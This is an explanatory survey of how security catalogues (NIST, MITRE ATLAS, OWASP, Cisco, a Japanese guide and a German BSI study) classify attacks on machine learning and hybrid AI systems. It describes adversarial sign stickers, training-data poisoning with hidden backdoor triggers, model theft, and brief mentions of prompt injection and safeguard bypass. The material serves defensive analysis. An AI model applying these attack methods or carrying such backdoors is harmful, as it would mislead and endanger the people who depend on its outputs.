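# Attack taxonomies for machine learning systems and their adaptation to specific architectures

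## What an attack pattern is

An attack pattern is an abstract description of one kind of attack on a computer system. It covers what the attacker needs, how the attack proceeds, what it achieves and how a defender can counter it. Security engineers collect attack patterns in catalogues and arrange them by a taxonomy, or scheme of classes. The practice began with ordinary software, and researchers have since extended it to artificial intelligence, where an attacker may tamper with the examples a system learns from, or the scene in front of its camera, without changing the program code.

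Before a defender can use a generic entry, someone has to adapt it by rewriting it in terms of one system's own inputs, models, outputs and connections. *Security of AI-Systems* (Müller, Vogt and colleagues, 2022) attempts this for AI that works with explicit knowledge. The study, written at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes the security of such systems as largely unexplored and offers most of its findings as hypotheses.

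### Trained models and explicit rules

One example of a machine learning system is a traffic-sign recogniser, which consists of a camera behind a car's windscreen and software that identifies the signs the car passes. The core of the software is usually a neural network, which *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes as a function with adjustable parameters. The network takes in an image as a long list of numbers and outputs a probability for each type of sign. The type with the highest probability is the answer. The network computes these probabilities through layers of simple arithmetic, each of which multiplies the previous layer's results by numbers known as weights.

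In the training phase, engineers supply thousands of images with the correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the total error as small as it can. The engineers then measure accuracy on images they held back. In the operational phase, the weights stay fixed and the network labels images that nobody has labelled before. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls the operational phase the "deployment stage".

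A neural network that recognizes stop signs holds only statistical relations between pixels and labels, not a definition of a stop sign. A symbolic method works on concepts that someone has defined. Müller and colleagues base the distinction on interpretation: a datum such as the number 20 has none, while a symbol such as 20 °C refers to a well-defined concept and combines with other symbols according to rules. A symbolic program for driving a car might contain a list of junctions and the rule that a stop sign at a junction obliges the driver to halt, and derive from them what the car should do next. The boundary is not sharp, since inductive logic programming learns logical rules from examples and specialists disagree about where Bayesian networks belong. The distinction still matters for security because, as Müller and colleagues note, an attacker cannot poison the training data of a method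 that does not learn from data, though the attacker may still be able to tamper with the rules.

### Four attacks on the recogniser

**Evasion** changes an input during operation so that an unchanged model gives a wrong output. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a network that they had trained on American signs labelled it Speed Limit 45. (The BSI study cites this experiment but misreports the result as a right-of-way sign.)

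The stickers were designed using an optimisation similar to training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes. Given an image *x*, the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* that makes the network assign *x* + *δ* to the attacker's chosen class. A change computed for a single photograph may fail at a different distance, from a different angle or in different light. Eykholt and colleagues therefore computed one *δ* that worked across many photographs of the sign, confined it to patches shaped like graffiti, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The network gave the attacker's label to every image in their stationary tests and to 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car.

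**Data poisoning** comes earlier. The attacker changes the training data so that the finished model later misbehaves. Gu and colleagues added their own falsely labelled pictures to the training set of a sign recogniser, which then mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a particular small object, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on clean signs fell by less than 1%, so a customer who tested the network on ordinary images would have had no reason to reject it. Such a hidden reaction is called a backdoor, and the object that sets it off is the trigger. The backdoor survived partial retraining. When Gu and colleagues adapted a network from American to Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Cruder poisoning aims only to make the model worse overall. Müller and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the customer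 would blame the quality of the data and have it changed.

These two attacks look alike on the road, since both end with a sticker on a stop sign. The evader has to compute a pattern that defeats a network whose training was not tampered with. The poisoner can use almost any sticker but must have gained access to the training process months earlier. Inspecting suppliers and training data could help against the poisoner but not the evader.

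**Privacy attacks** recover information about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a particular record was part of the training set. In an example from Müller and colleagues, a cancer centre offers an online risk calculator, and an attacker who establishes that a person's data was used to train the model learns that the person was a patient. Other attacks reconstruct the data themselves. One research group recovered approximate face images from a face-recognition system using only the person's name and the ability to send queries. Privacy attacks matter less for a sign recogniser, unless the training photographs also show pedestrians, houses or number plates.

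In **model theft**, an attacker copies the model, for example by sending the recogniser many images, recording its answers and training a second network to give the same ones. The attacker may want to save the cost of development, or may want a copy on which to compute stickers. Vassilev and colleagues classify model theft under privacy, a term their field uses for secrets about both the model and the data. Müller and colleagues put the two kinds of secret in separate categories.

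An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their actions. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals, typically the answers to queries. Gray-box attackers fall between the two and may know the architecture but not the weights. Eykholt and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker and justified this partly by noting that an attacker could get close to full knowledge by stealing the model. A black-box attacker usually computes the sticker on a publicly available substitute network and hopes that it also works on the real one.

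An attacker who breaks into the manufacturer's server can skip all this and overwrite the weights or rules directly. Müller and colleagues class such break-ins as cybersecurity problems, for which the remedy is mostly better access control. They reserve the term "AI security" for methods fitted to the weaknesses of a particular algorithm.

### From design patterns to a catalogue

Engineers record such attacks as attack patterns, a format older than most of the attacks themselves. *Attack Patterns as a Knowledge Resource for Building Secure Software* (Barnum and Sethi, 2007) traces the format to design patterns, which Christopher Alexander introduced in the 1960s and 1970s and Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides popularised among programmers in a 1995 book. A design pattern describes a recurring problem and a general solution to it, without specifying code. In an attack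 pattern, the problem is the attacker's objective and the solution is the common way of reaching it.

The term "attack pattern" dates from about 2001. Greg Hoglund and Gary McGraw brought it to a wider readership in 2004 with their book *Exploiting Software*. Several groups then took it up, but they had no agreed definition and no neutral body to collect the results. Barnum and Sethi supplied a definition and a template as part of Build Security In, a programme that the US Department of Homeland Security sponsored. The same department set up the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC), a public list that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The list first appeared in 2007, according to MITRE's *About CAPEC*. *CAPEC List Version 3.9* contains 559 attack patterns.

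Authors often confuse the terms "attack pattern", "catalogue" and "taxonomy", and CAPEC illustrates the difference. Each of its 559 entries is an attack pattern, and the whole list is a catalogue. MITRE arranges the entries both by the mechanism of the attack and by the domain of the target, so the catalogue has two taxonomies.

A threat model describes who might attack a particular system, or a particular situation in which people use such systems, and what those attackers can access, know and want. In a compact example from Gu and colleagues, a user sends a network's architecture to an outside trainer, who returns the weights. The user accepts them only if the network reaches a set accuracy on images the trainer has not seen. The trainer can change anything about the training but not the architecture. A catalogue can help an analyst fill in a threat model, but no catalogue contains the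 threat model for the analyst's own system.

CAPEC also classifies its entries by level of abstraction. A "standard" pattern is a specific type of a more abstract "meta" pattern, and a "detailed" pattern uses a specific technique against a specific technology. MITRE says that defending against a detailed pattern often requires a specific protection mechanism.

Barnum and Sethi consider a pattern too generic if a developer cannot learn from it which part of the software the attacker targets, how the malicious input gets in and how to avoid the problem. Their example is the statement that an unexpectedly large input makes an application crash. They consider a pattern too specific if it cannot help anyone find new weaknesses in other software.

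### The template, filled in for a sticker

The 2007 template has eleven fields. Müller and colleagues use eight, and credit a 2013 version of the template to the US Cybersecurity & Infrastructure Security Agency. The table fills in those eight fields for the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues.

| Field | What belongs in it | Entry for the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Name and classification | A unique label and the class of attack | Sticker attack on a traffic-sign recogniser; evasion |
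| Prerequisites | Conditions without which the attack fails | The car relies on camera images of signs; the attacker can touch a sign and has the network, or a close copy |
| Description | The chain of actions | Photograph the sign from many positions, compute a pattern, print it, cut it out, stick it on |
| Method of attack | The route into the system | A physical change to an object in front of the camera |
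| Motivation and consequences | The technical result, as distinct from the attacker's final goal | The network labels a stop sign as a speed limit; the car may drive on into the junction |
| Skill or knowledge | A rough level, and of what kind | High for computing the pattern, low for sticking it on |
| Resources | Tools, time, machines | A camera, a colour printer, a computer that can run the network |
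| Mitigations | Ways to resist the attack or limit the damage | Train on stickered signs with correct labels; compare several frames before acting |

The last field, the remedy, is the weak one for machine learning. Barnum and Sethi illustrate their template with a web form that passes whatever a visitor types as a username straight to the computer's command line. A visitor who types a semicolon and a second command can delete every file the program has access to. The remedy is to define what a valid username looks like and refuse everything else. Nobody can write such a definition for photographs of stop signs, many of which carry real graffiti. Taking a majority vote across frames does not obviously help either, because the sticker works in 84.8% of them. Vassilev and colleagues say that most defences against attacks on machine learning are empirical and lack the guarantees of modern cryptography.

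Müller and colleagues left out the fields for references, related weaknesses and "context description", which names the platform or type of architecture a pattern applies to. Their study makes up for the missing context description by discussing attacks method by method, but an entry copied out of its chapter loses that information.

### What the entry leaves open

Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand before giving it to their network. A car has nobody to crop its images, so it needs a detector, a program that first finds the sign in the whole scene. Within months, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported the finding in its title, and Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did defeat a detector. The table above fits either case.

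Commercial cars add further components. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published sticker methods, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, and tested them on four recent car models from popular brands. They aimed to make the car miss a sign altogether, and they computed the stickers on public substitute networks, as a black-box attacker would. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and substitute, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, far below the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to unfamiliar networks. The tests included only three runs per combination, at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park.

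Memory may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. To fool such a car, a hiding sticker has to work at every moment when the camera could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and, unrealistically, that they are independent. A sticker with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment keeps it hidden throughout about 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). A fake sign with only a 10% chance of being detected at each moment is detected at least once in about 65% of approaches (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

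Memory alone cannot explain why some cars resisted the stickers, though, because the one car without memory also resisted every sticker and the one car that the stickers defeated has it. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows what else differs between the cars.

Keeping a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it protects against stickers that hide real signs, but it also makes fake signs more dangerous. To decide whether to keep the memory, shorten it or check its contents against a map, a defender needs to know which signs the car stores, what clears them and what the car does in response. The eight fields filled in above include none of this information and would be the same for all four cars.

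## How general catalogues sort attacks

The general catalogues of attacks on machine learning list many of the same attacks, but their editors sort them by different principles. NIST sorts mainly by what the attacker wants to damage. MITRE sorts by the step an intrusion has reached. OWASP, an international organisation for software security, ranks risks by importance. The sorting principle affects which attacks a defender finds grouped together and which are left out.

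Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a sign recogniser that made it read a stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. This attack is useful for comparing the catalogues because each classifies it differently.

### Sorting by the attacker's goal

In NIST's taxonomy, published in March 2025 as NIST AI 100-2 E2025, Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

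The top-level division is between predictive and generative AI. A predictive system assigns a label or a number to an input, as the sign recogniser does. A generative system produces new content. The most familiar examples are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The two categories overlap because people also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text. Anyone who defends a generative model used this way needs both halves of the taxonomy.

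The life-cycle dimension separates attacks on training from attacks on the deployed model. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker has to alter the training data and later present the trigger to the deployed model. Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data, but classify them as poisoning, a training-stage class. A defender who looks only at the listed stage could miss the second opportunity to stop the attack, when the trigger appears in the model's input.

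Attacks on predictive systems have three possible goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker tries to deny other users timely and reliable service. In an integrity violation, the attacker tries to make the model produce wrong outputs. In a privacy compromise, the attacker tries to obtain information about the model or its data. Attacks on generative systems can also have a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions the developer built in to prevent harmful uses.

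Vassilev and colleagues draw the predictive half as three circles, each with an attacker's goal at the centre. The capabilities needed to reach that goal form the outer ring, and the attack classes are attached to the capabilities. Five of the six capabilities are powers: control of the training data, of the model's parameters, of the inputs during operation or of the source code, and the ability to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can add pictures to the training set but cannot choose their labels.

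The outer ring is probably the most useful part for a defender, who often knows what outsiders can reach before knowing what they want. For example, if a manufacturer puts its recogniser online and lets anyone submit pictures, outsiders have query access, which the diagram connects to black-box evasion, model theft, membership inference and energy-latency attacks (which waste the system's computing time). If no outsider can touch the training data, labels, parameters or source code, the poisoning classes do not apply.

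Vassilev and colleagues' five-dimension taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary security taxonomies. Neither half of the taxonomy covers programs that make decisions by applying handwritten rules.

The 2025 edition of the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues replaced one from 2023. It added an index of attacks and expanded the literature review to more than 400 references, according to *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025). NIST's publication page records a corrected file in April 2025 and, in June 2025, an error on page x, where the index begins. The page lists no later edition.

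### Sorting by the steps of an intrusion

MITRE, which maintains the CAPEC list, also maintains a catalogue for AI called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. MITRE and Microsoft started ATLAS in 2020 under another name. In spring 2021, Cardiff University, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and several other organisations joined them for a second version, and according to MITRE, the catalogue took its present name then.

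ATLAS has four kinds of entry that matter for sorting:

- A **tactic** is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as Reconnaissance or Initial Access.
- A **technique** is a method of achieving it, such as Poison Training Data.
- A **sub-technique** is a narrower form of a technique. Supply-chain compromise, for example, has separate sub-techniques for data and for models.
- A **case study** is a recorded attack, broken down into the techniques the attacker used, in sequence.

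MITRE arranges its tactics as the columns of a matrix, with the techniques listed under each one. From left to right, the columns roughly follow an intrusion from gathering information to causing damage. A tactic is therefore usually an intermediate aim, whereas a goal in NIST's taxonomy is the system property that the attacker ultimately violates.

Fourteen of the tactics in ATLAS come from ATT&CK. The other two, which MITRE added, are AI Model Access, which covers everything from sending queries to having the weights, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model or computing an adversarial sticker. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a threat model built around computers and networks cannot represent these two stages.

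MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. By September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. For version 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026, MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques. CyberDefenders also reports 57 case studies and a total of about 170 techniques and sub-techniques. That explains why EC-Council, a certification body, writes of "170 techniques"; it also counts 35 mitigations. A paper from September 2026 lists a tactic called AI Attack Adaptation where the May release has AI Attack Staging, so MITRE may have renamed it.

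A Microsoft exercise illustrates the value of recording the order. As CyberDefenders retells it, in 2020 Microsoft's own red team, a group that attacks its employer's systems to find weaknesses, targeted an internal model that automatically allocated cloud resources. The account is second-hand and gives no measurements, but the sequence is clear:

1. The team sent queries to the model through its ordinary interface (AI Model Access).
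2. It used the answers to build a working copy (model theft).
3. It searched for inputs that the copy mishandled (AI Attack Staging).
4. It sent those inputs to the real model, which approved resources it should have refused (evasion).

NIST's taxonomy splits this exercise into two entries, model extraction under privacy and evasion under integrity. Both are correct, but separating them hides that the extraction made the evasion possible. A defender who reads the steps in order can see that limiting or monitoring queries might have stopped the attack long before anyone submitted a harmful input.

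#### Real traffic, sorted by tactic

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) sorted real traffic by ATLAS tactic. The researchers set up four decoy servers that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines, but ran no model. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests only queried the server's available models or software version. Other requests were attempts to read password files, run cryptocurrency-mining code or create a model under the name of a well-known one.

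Elzer and colleagues found behaviour matching 14 of the 16 tactics. The same behaviour often appeared under several tactics, because a tactic describes the purpose of an action and one action can have several purposes. Connecting without a password appears under both Initial Access and AI Model Access, since connecting to an open server gives access to both the machine and the model. Path traversal, in which the attacker enters a file path where the server expects a model's name, appears under Execution, Discovery and Collection.

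The two empty columns were Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement (moving from one part of the environment to another). These gaps are weak evidence about attackers, because the decoys had nothing behind them to move into and nobody could use stolen credentials on them.

#### How much evidence an entry has behind it

CyberDefenders describes the ATLAS case studies as real attacks on real systems and "not hypotheticals". Some plainly are, such as an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that MITRE says caused losses of more than $77 million. The techniques have a broader basis. MITRE says in *ATLAS*, the introduction to the project's public files, that it draws on real-world observations, red-team demonstrations and "the state of the possible from academic research".

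Since September 2025, MITRE has attached a maturity level to each technique. The level "feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. MITRE has also added a filter for these levels (Cunningham, 2026, *Secure AI v2 Release*). The levels improve on a flat list because they let readers distinguish laboratory results from techniques that attackers use. They would also be useful in the BSI study, where most of the patterns are hypotheses.

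### Ranking by importance

OWASP's list for applications built on language models instead ranks ten risks by importance. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August 2026 and maps its risks to NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS and CWE, a public list of software weaknesses.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the language model follows as an instruction, remains first in the new order. The next four are disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (an application that lets the model do more than it should), supply-chain risks, and data and model poisoning. The last five are unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling.

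These ten risks are of different kinds. Prompt injection is an attack, improper output handling is a developer's mistake, and misinformation is a result that can occur without an attacker. This mix is reasonable in a list meant to tell a busy team where to start, but it makes the list a poor taxonomy, because a single incident that involves an attack, a mistake and a result can count as three risks.

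Ranks also change between editions. Data and model poisoning was fourth in the 2025 edition, which The Cyber Panel (2025) reproduces. It is now fifth, and supply-chain risks are fourth. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third and pushed other entries down, so poisoning could drop without becoming less dangerous. An old policy document that cites "LLM04" without a year could now point readers to the wrong risk.

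Catalogues can also drop entries. OWASP removed model theft from its list in the 2025 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, although attackers could still copy models. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories, reordered eight and renamed one, so model theft is still missing.

The evidence behind the ranking seems to have improved. OWASP says that the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents. In a press release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says this is the first edition in which the community's ranking was weighed against a large body of incident data. He adds that expert opinion and the incident data match most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity supports the project and worked with MITRE on the ATLAS techniques for agents, so Bargury has an interest in that conclusion. Even a well-supported ranking describes the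 average application, and excessive agency poses little risk for a language model with no tools or permissions, however high it ranks.

### Separating the attack from its effect

Kiribuchi and colleagues wrote their guide partly because some catalogues mix attack methods with attackers' goals. They marked each known attack on a diagram of a general AI system, at the component it targets. Then they grouped similar attacks into eleven types, labelled A to K, and linked these to eleven impacts, such as model leakage, model malfunction and computational waste. The impacts fall under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three traditional concerns of computer security.

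General catalogues name attacks by method. "Prompt injection" and "jailbreak" often refer to the same attack, but "jailbreak" describes the outcome, a model that no longer follows its restrictions. Kiribuchi and colleagues therefore use "prompt injection" for the attack and list "safeguard bypass" as one of its impacts. A defender can look up an attack's likely effects or the attacks that could have caused an observed effect.

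The diagram by Kiribuchi and colleagues has a training environment and an operation environment. In the training environment, engineers train the model and adjust it further. In the operation environment, the model is part of an application, receives data from people, sensors or other systems, and may consult outside knowledge or use connected programs. Data from operation can also be used for further training.

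Attacks in which user input later becomes training data are hard to classify in any scheme that separates attacks by life-cycle stage. CyberDefenders gives Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of data poisoning. Tay learned from live conversations in 2016. Users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. Their messages were operational input when sent and became training material afterwards. An analyst who assumes that only insiders can poison training data would miss an attacker who needs only an ordinary user account.

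The lookup table for reverse searches is incomplete. Kiribuchi and colleagues' main table links training data leakage to four causes: attacks that gather information about the data, model poisoning, data poisoning, and adversarial fine-tuning, which means retraining a model for a harmful purpose. The lookup table lists only the first, so a team that used it alone to investigate a leak would not think to check for poisoning.

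Kiribuchi and colleagues acknowledge that federated learning does not fit into a general diagram. In this approach, many participants jointly train one model by sending updates to a central server that combines them, and a malicious participant can attack through those updates. Kiribuchi and colleagues say that such architectures need separate analyses.

### One tree for every threat

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025), from a company that sells security products, tries to bring everything into one framework. It arranges attacks in a tree of 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Below these are procedures, the exact instructions and tools for an attack, which the report does not count because there are too many and they change too fast. A separate part covers 25 categories of harmful content and safety problems,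 which matter even without a break-in.

The tree assigns each technique to one objective, which avoids the repetition in NIST's index. Direct prompt injection, for example, is one of four main techniques under Goal Hijacking. But Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several objectives or forms an intermediate step in a longer attack, and the tree leaves out these connections.

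Chang and colleagues also compare their framework with three others on seven points, including supply chains, life-cycle coverage, and systems with several agents or tools. Cisco's framework receives a "yes" on all seven, while ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP receive one each. The comparison deserves little weight because the vendor chose the criteria and awarded the marks. At least one mark is also doubtful. Chang and colleagues give ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, although MITRE had announced techniques for AI agents that September. The seven points may still be useful as a list of topics that a catalogue could cover. The schemes are also less independent of each other than the comparison suggests, since two of the six people who wrote NIST's taxonomy work at Cisco.

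### The Post-it backdoor in five schemes

The table classifies the backdoor by Gu and colleagues. In their scenario, an outside firm trains the network for a customer. The ATLAS identifiers follow the mapping by Kiribuchi and colleagues.

| Scheme | Sorting principle | Place of the backdoor | What a defender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | System type, stage, goal, capability, knowledge | Predictive AI, training stage, integrity: Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023) | The attacker needs access to training and must later show the trigger |
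| ATLAS | Steps of an intrusion | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020); for the customer, also a compromised supply chain for models (AML.T0010.003) | How the backdoor reached the customer, and what may come before and after |
| OWASP language-model list, 2026 | Importance | None, since the recogniser is not a language model; in a language model, Data and Model Poisoning (fifth) | How urgent the risk is compared with nine others |
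| Kiribuchi and colleagues | Method, linked to impacts | Data Poisoning (D), leading to Model Malfunction (6) | Which failure to expect |
| Cisco | Objective, then technique | A compromise of model and data integrity, during training | In which phase to place a defence |

Two of the rows depend on whose perspective the analyst takes. To the outside firm, the attack is a change to the training data. The customer never sees that data and receives only a corrupted network from a supplier. NIST's taxonomy also covers this view, as Model Poisoning under supply-chain attacks (NISTAML.051). Both entries fit, but the defence for the first is to inspect the pictures, and the defence for the second is to examine the delivered network.

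### Where the classes overlap

NIST's index has 36 lines but only 23 distinct identifiers, because Vassilev and colleagues repeat an attack under every goal it can serve. Prompt injection, for example, appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. By contrast, model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters, has three identifiers, depending on whether it is used to disrupt the service, falsify results or corrupt a supply chain. Corrupting a supply chain is a route into the system rather than a goal, so the index sorts attacks by both goal and route at the same level.

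Kiribuchi and colleagues object that such overlaps make the taxonomy hard to use, particularly for practitioners. The overlaps do make it harder to navigate, but they are also informative. A team that cares only about keeping its service running can find prompt injection among the availability entries, where it might not have expected it.

Translating from one catalogue to another loses detail. The Japanese guide distinguishes three ways of recovering training data:

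- *Attribute inference* fills in an unknown fact about a known person.
- *Model inversion* produces a typical example of a class, such as an average-looking face.
- *Data reconstruction* recovers a specific record from the model's internal values.

All three correspond to a single NIST entry, Reconstruction. Someone who starts from that entry cannot tell which of the three an earlier analyst meant, although exposing a typical face is a very different loss from exposing an individual patient's record.

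In the other direction, the guide's single class of data poisoning corresponds to five NIST entries and five ATLAS entries, so converting from NIST to ATLAS through the guide turns one precise entry into five candidates. Converting back to NIST would match the Post-it backdoor to Clean-label Backdoor, among other entries. That match is wrong because a clean-label attacker does not control the labels, whereas Gu and colleagues falsified theirs. Automatic conversion between catalogues will produce such errors unless someone checks each match against the attack itself.

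Some attacks have no counterpart in a given catalogue. In a Rowhammer attack, someone with access to a computer's physical memory disturbs the values stored there. Kiribuchi and colleagues say this can leak a model or make it malfunction. They found no entry for the attack in ATLAS, and in NIST's taxonomy they could match it only to model theft, which covers the leak but not the malfunction.

### Connections inside the system

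All five schemes in the table above classify what happens to the recogniser, so every row is the same for two cars that have the same poisoned recogniser but use its output differently. One car might show the output as a symbol on the dashboard, while the other passes it to a rule-based program that decides whether the car must halt. When the Post-it note appears, the driver of the first car sees the wrong symbol but may still brake, while the second car may drive into the junction.

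The catalogues refer to connections in general terms. ATLAS includes Lateral Movement, and the diagram by Kiribuchi and colleagues shows data passing from training to operation and back. Chang and colleagues address connections most directly, with an objective called Communication Compromise, which includes injecting or altering messages at poorly defined boundaries between components. These entries show that connections can be attacked or exploited, but they don't identify the connections in a particular system.

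A general catalogue cannot specify how an attack on one component will affect another, because the effect depends on what the receiving component does with the data. A system with *n* components has up to *n*(*n* − 1) one-way connections, which makes 2 for a pair of modules and 20 for five, and the effect can differ for each. Suppose an attack makes a classifier mislabel a road sign as a speed limit. A rule-based program that compares the label with a map might detect that a speed limit makes no sense at that junction. A program without a map has no way to check the label, so it applies its rules correctly to a false fact and makes the decision the attacker wanted, even though its own code and rules are intact.

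## Generic patterns for systems with neural and symbolic parts

Hybrid systems, also called neuro-symbolic systems, combine a neural network with a component that works on explicit knowledge. An example is a car that passes its sign recogniser's label to a rule-based program. Müller and colleagues devised six generic attack patterns for such systems. Each pattern specifies an action (manipulate or steal) and what the attacker acts on (an input, a model or an output). An analyst who also knows how the components connect can trace a change from where it enters the system to where it does harm.

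### The BSI study

According to DFKI's project page, *BSI_SiKI2*, the BSI commissioned the study to record the state of research and to analyse how far, and under which conditions, hybrid methods might be more secure than purely non-symbolic ones. Christian Müller, Roland Vogt, Andreas Nonnengart, Matthias Klusch and André Meyer-Vitali wrote the study. The BSI lists it beside one on neural networks whose data or trained models come from external sources.

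Because there was so little earlier research, Müller and colleagues argued partly by analogy with AI safety, where researchers examine how a system copes with unintended changes, such as nightfall or the roads of another country. They see reasons to think that a method that withstands such changes will also be harder to attack, but they warn that a robustness test cannot replace a security check. An attacker doesn't choose changes at random, so a recogniser that correctly reads 999 out of 1,000 naturally dirty signs may still fail on a pattern that someone has computed for it.

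They call the attacks on their application examples "mostly hypothetical" at the end of their chapter on symbolic methods, and they end their chapter on hybrid systems by calling for experiments. The six patterns are therefore best read as questions to ask about a system.

Research that combines neural and symbolic methods in computer security has grown since 2022. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025), a review that now extends to spring 2026, analysed 103 publications and classed 77 as genuine combinations. The applications include detecting intrusions, analysing malware and finding vulnerabilities. Papers on these systems do not necessarily test whether someone can attack the systems themselves.

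### How to draw a hybrid system

The BSI study uses the diagram language of *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Harmelen and ten Teije, 2019), which was developed to compare hybrid systems. Ovals represent algorithms, and boxes represent their inputs and outputs, which are either data or symbols. An algorithm marked "ML" (machine learning) derives general statements from particular cases, and one marked "KR" (knowledge representation) applies general statements to particular cases.

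With these few shapes they could draw AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as a hybrid system:

data → ML → symbols → KR → symbols

A learned component evaluates board positions, and a conventional search program uses the evaluations to choose a move. Van Harmelen and ten Teije checked their patterns against more than 50 papers and reported that the patterns covered every system in those papers.

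Van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, expanded the notation to four kinds of element:

- An **instance** (rectangle) is a single item that enters or leaves a process. It is either data, such as a photograph, or a symbol, such as the label "stop".
- A **model** (hexagon) is a general description of things and their relationships. It is either statistical, like the weights of a neural network, or semantic, like a set of rules or an ontology (a formal description of the concepts in a field).
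- A **process** (oval) generates, transforms or draws inferences from instances and models.
- An **actor** (triangle) is a person, software agent or robot that starts processes in pursuit of goals.

The hexagon is the most useful addition for a security analyst. The 2019 notation had an oval for the learning algorithm but no separate shape for the weights it produces. An attacker can copy or overwrite weights, so a diagram used to find targets has to show them.

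The car with the rule-based program needs three processes in this notation. A training process turns labelled photographs into a statistical model. An inference process applies that model to a new photograph and produces the symbol "stop". A second inference process applies a semantic model (the list of junctions and the traffic rules) to that symbol and produces the instruction to halt. The engineer who wrote the rules beforehand is an actor in this notation.

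Van Bekkum and colleagues call both inferences deduction, because each applies a general model to a particular case. They also use the notation to define hybrid systems. A system that only trains a model on data and then applies it is a machine learning system, one that only applies a semantic model to symbols is a knowledge representation system, and any other combination of their basic building blocks is hybrid.

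Van Bekkum and colleagues defined actors in the language but largely left them for future work. In *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Actors*, Meyer-Vitali, Mulder and de Boer (2021) added actors to the diagrams, partly because drawing them may help settle who owns a model and who is responsible for it. Meyer-Vitali later co-wrote the BSI study and brought the language to it.

According to *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a 2025 extension added generative models because the older building blocks could not describe a language model that writes text. In *Pattern-based AI Risk Assessment*, Ikhsan, Kiesling and colleagues link such diagrams to reusable risk descriptions.

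### Two modules and an interface

Müller and colleagues simplify the diagrams by dividing a hybrid system into a neural part, the N-module, and a symbolic part, the S-module. Each module has an input, a model and an output, so there are six targets.

The N-module's model includes the network's architecture and weights, the settings engineers chose for training, and any auxiliary data the module stores. The S-module's model contains the knowledge the module reasons with. For a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions, this knowledge includes the available actions, the current problem and the partial plans the program builds.

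Müller and colleagues then assume that every hybrid system has a system interface through which someone can read and change all six targets. This assumption helps the analyst find attacks, but a particular product may not have such an interface. For example, a car's owner normally cannot edit its traffic rules, but the manufacturer's engineers can. The analyst has to replace the assumed interface with a list of the real access points and who can use each one.

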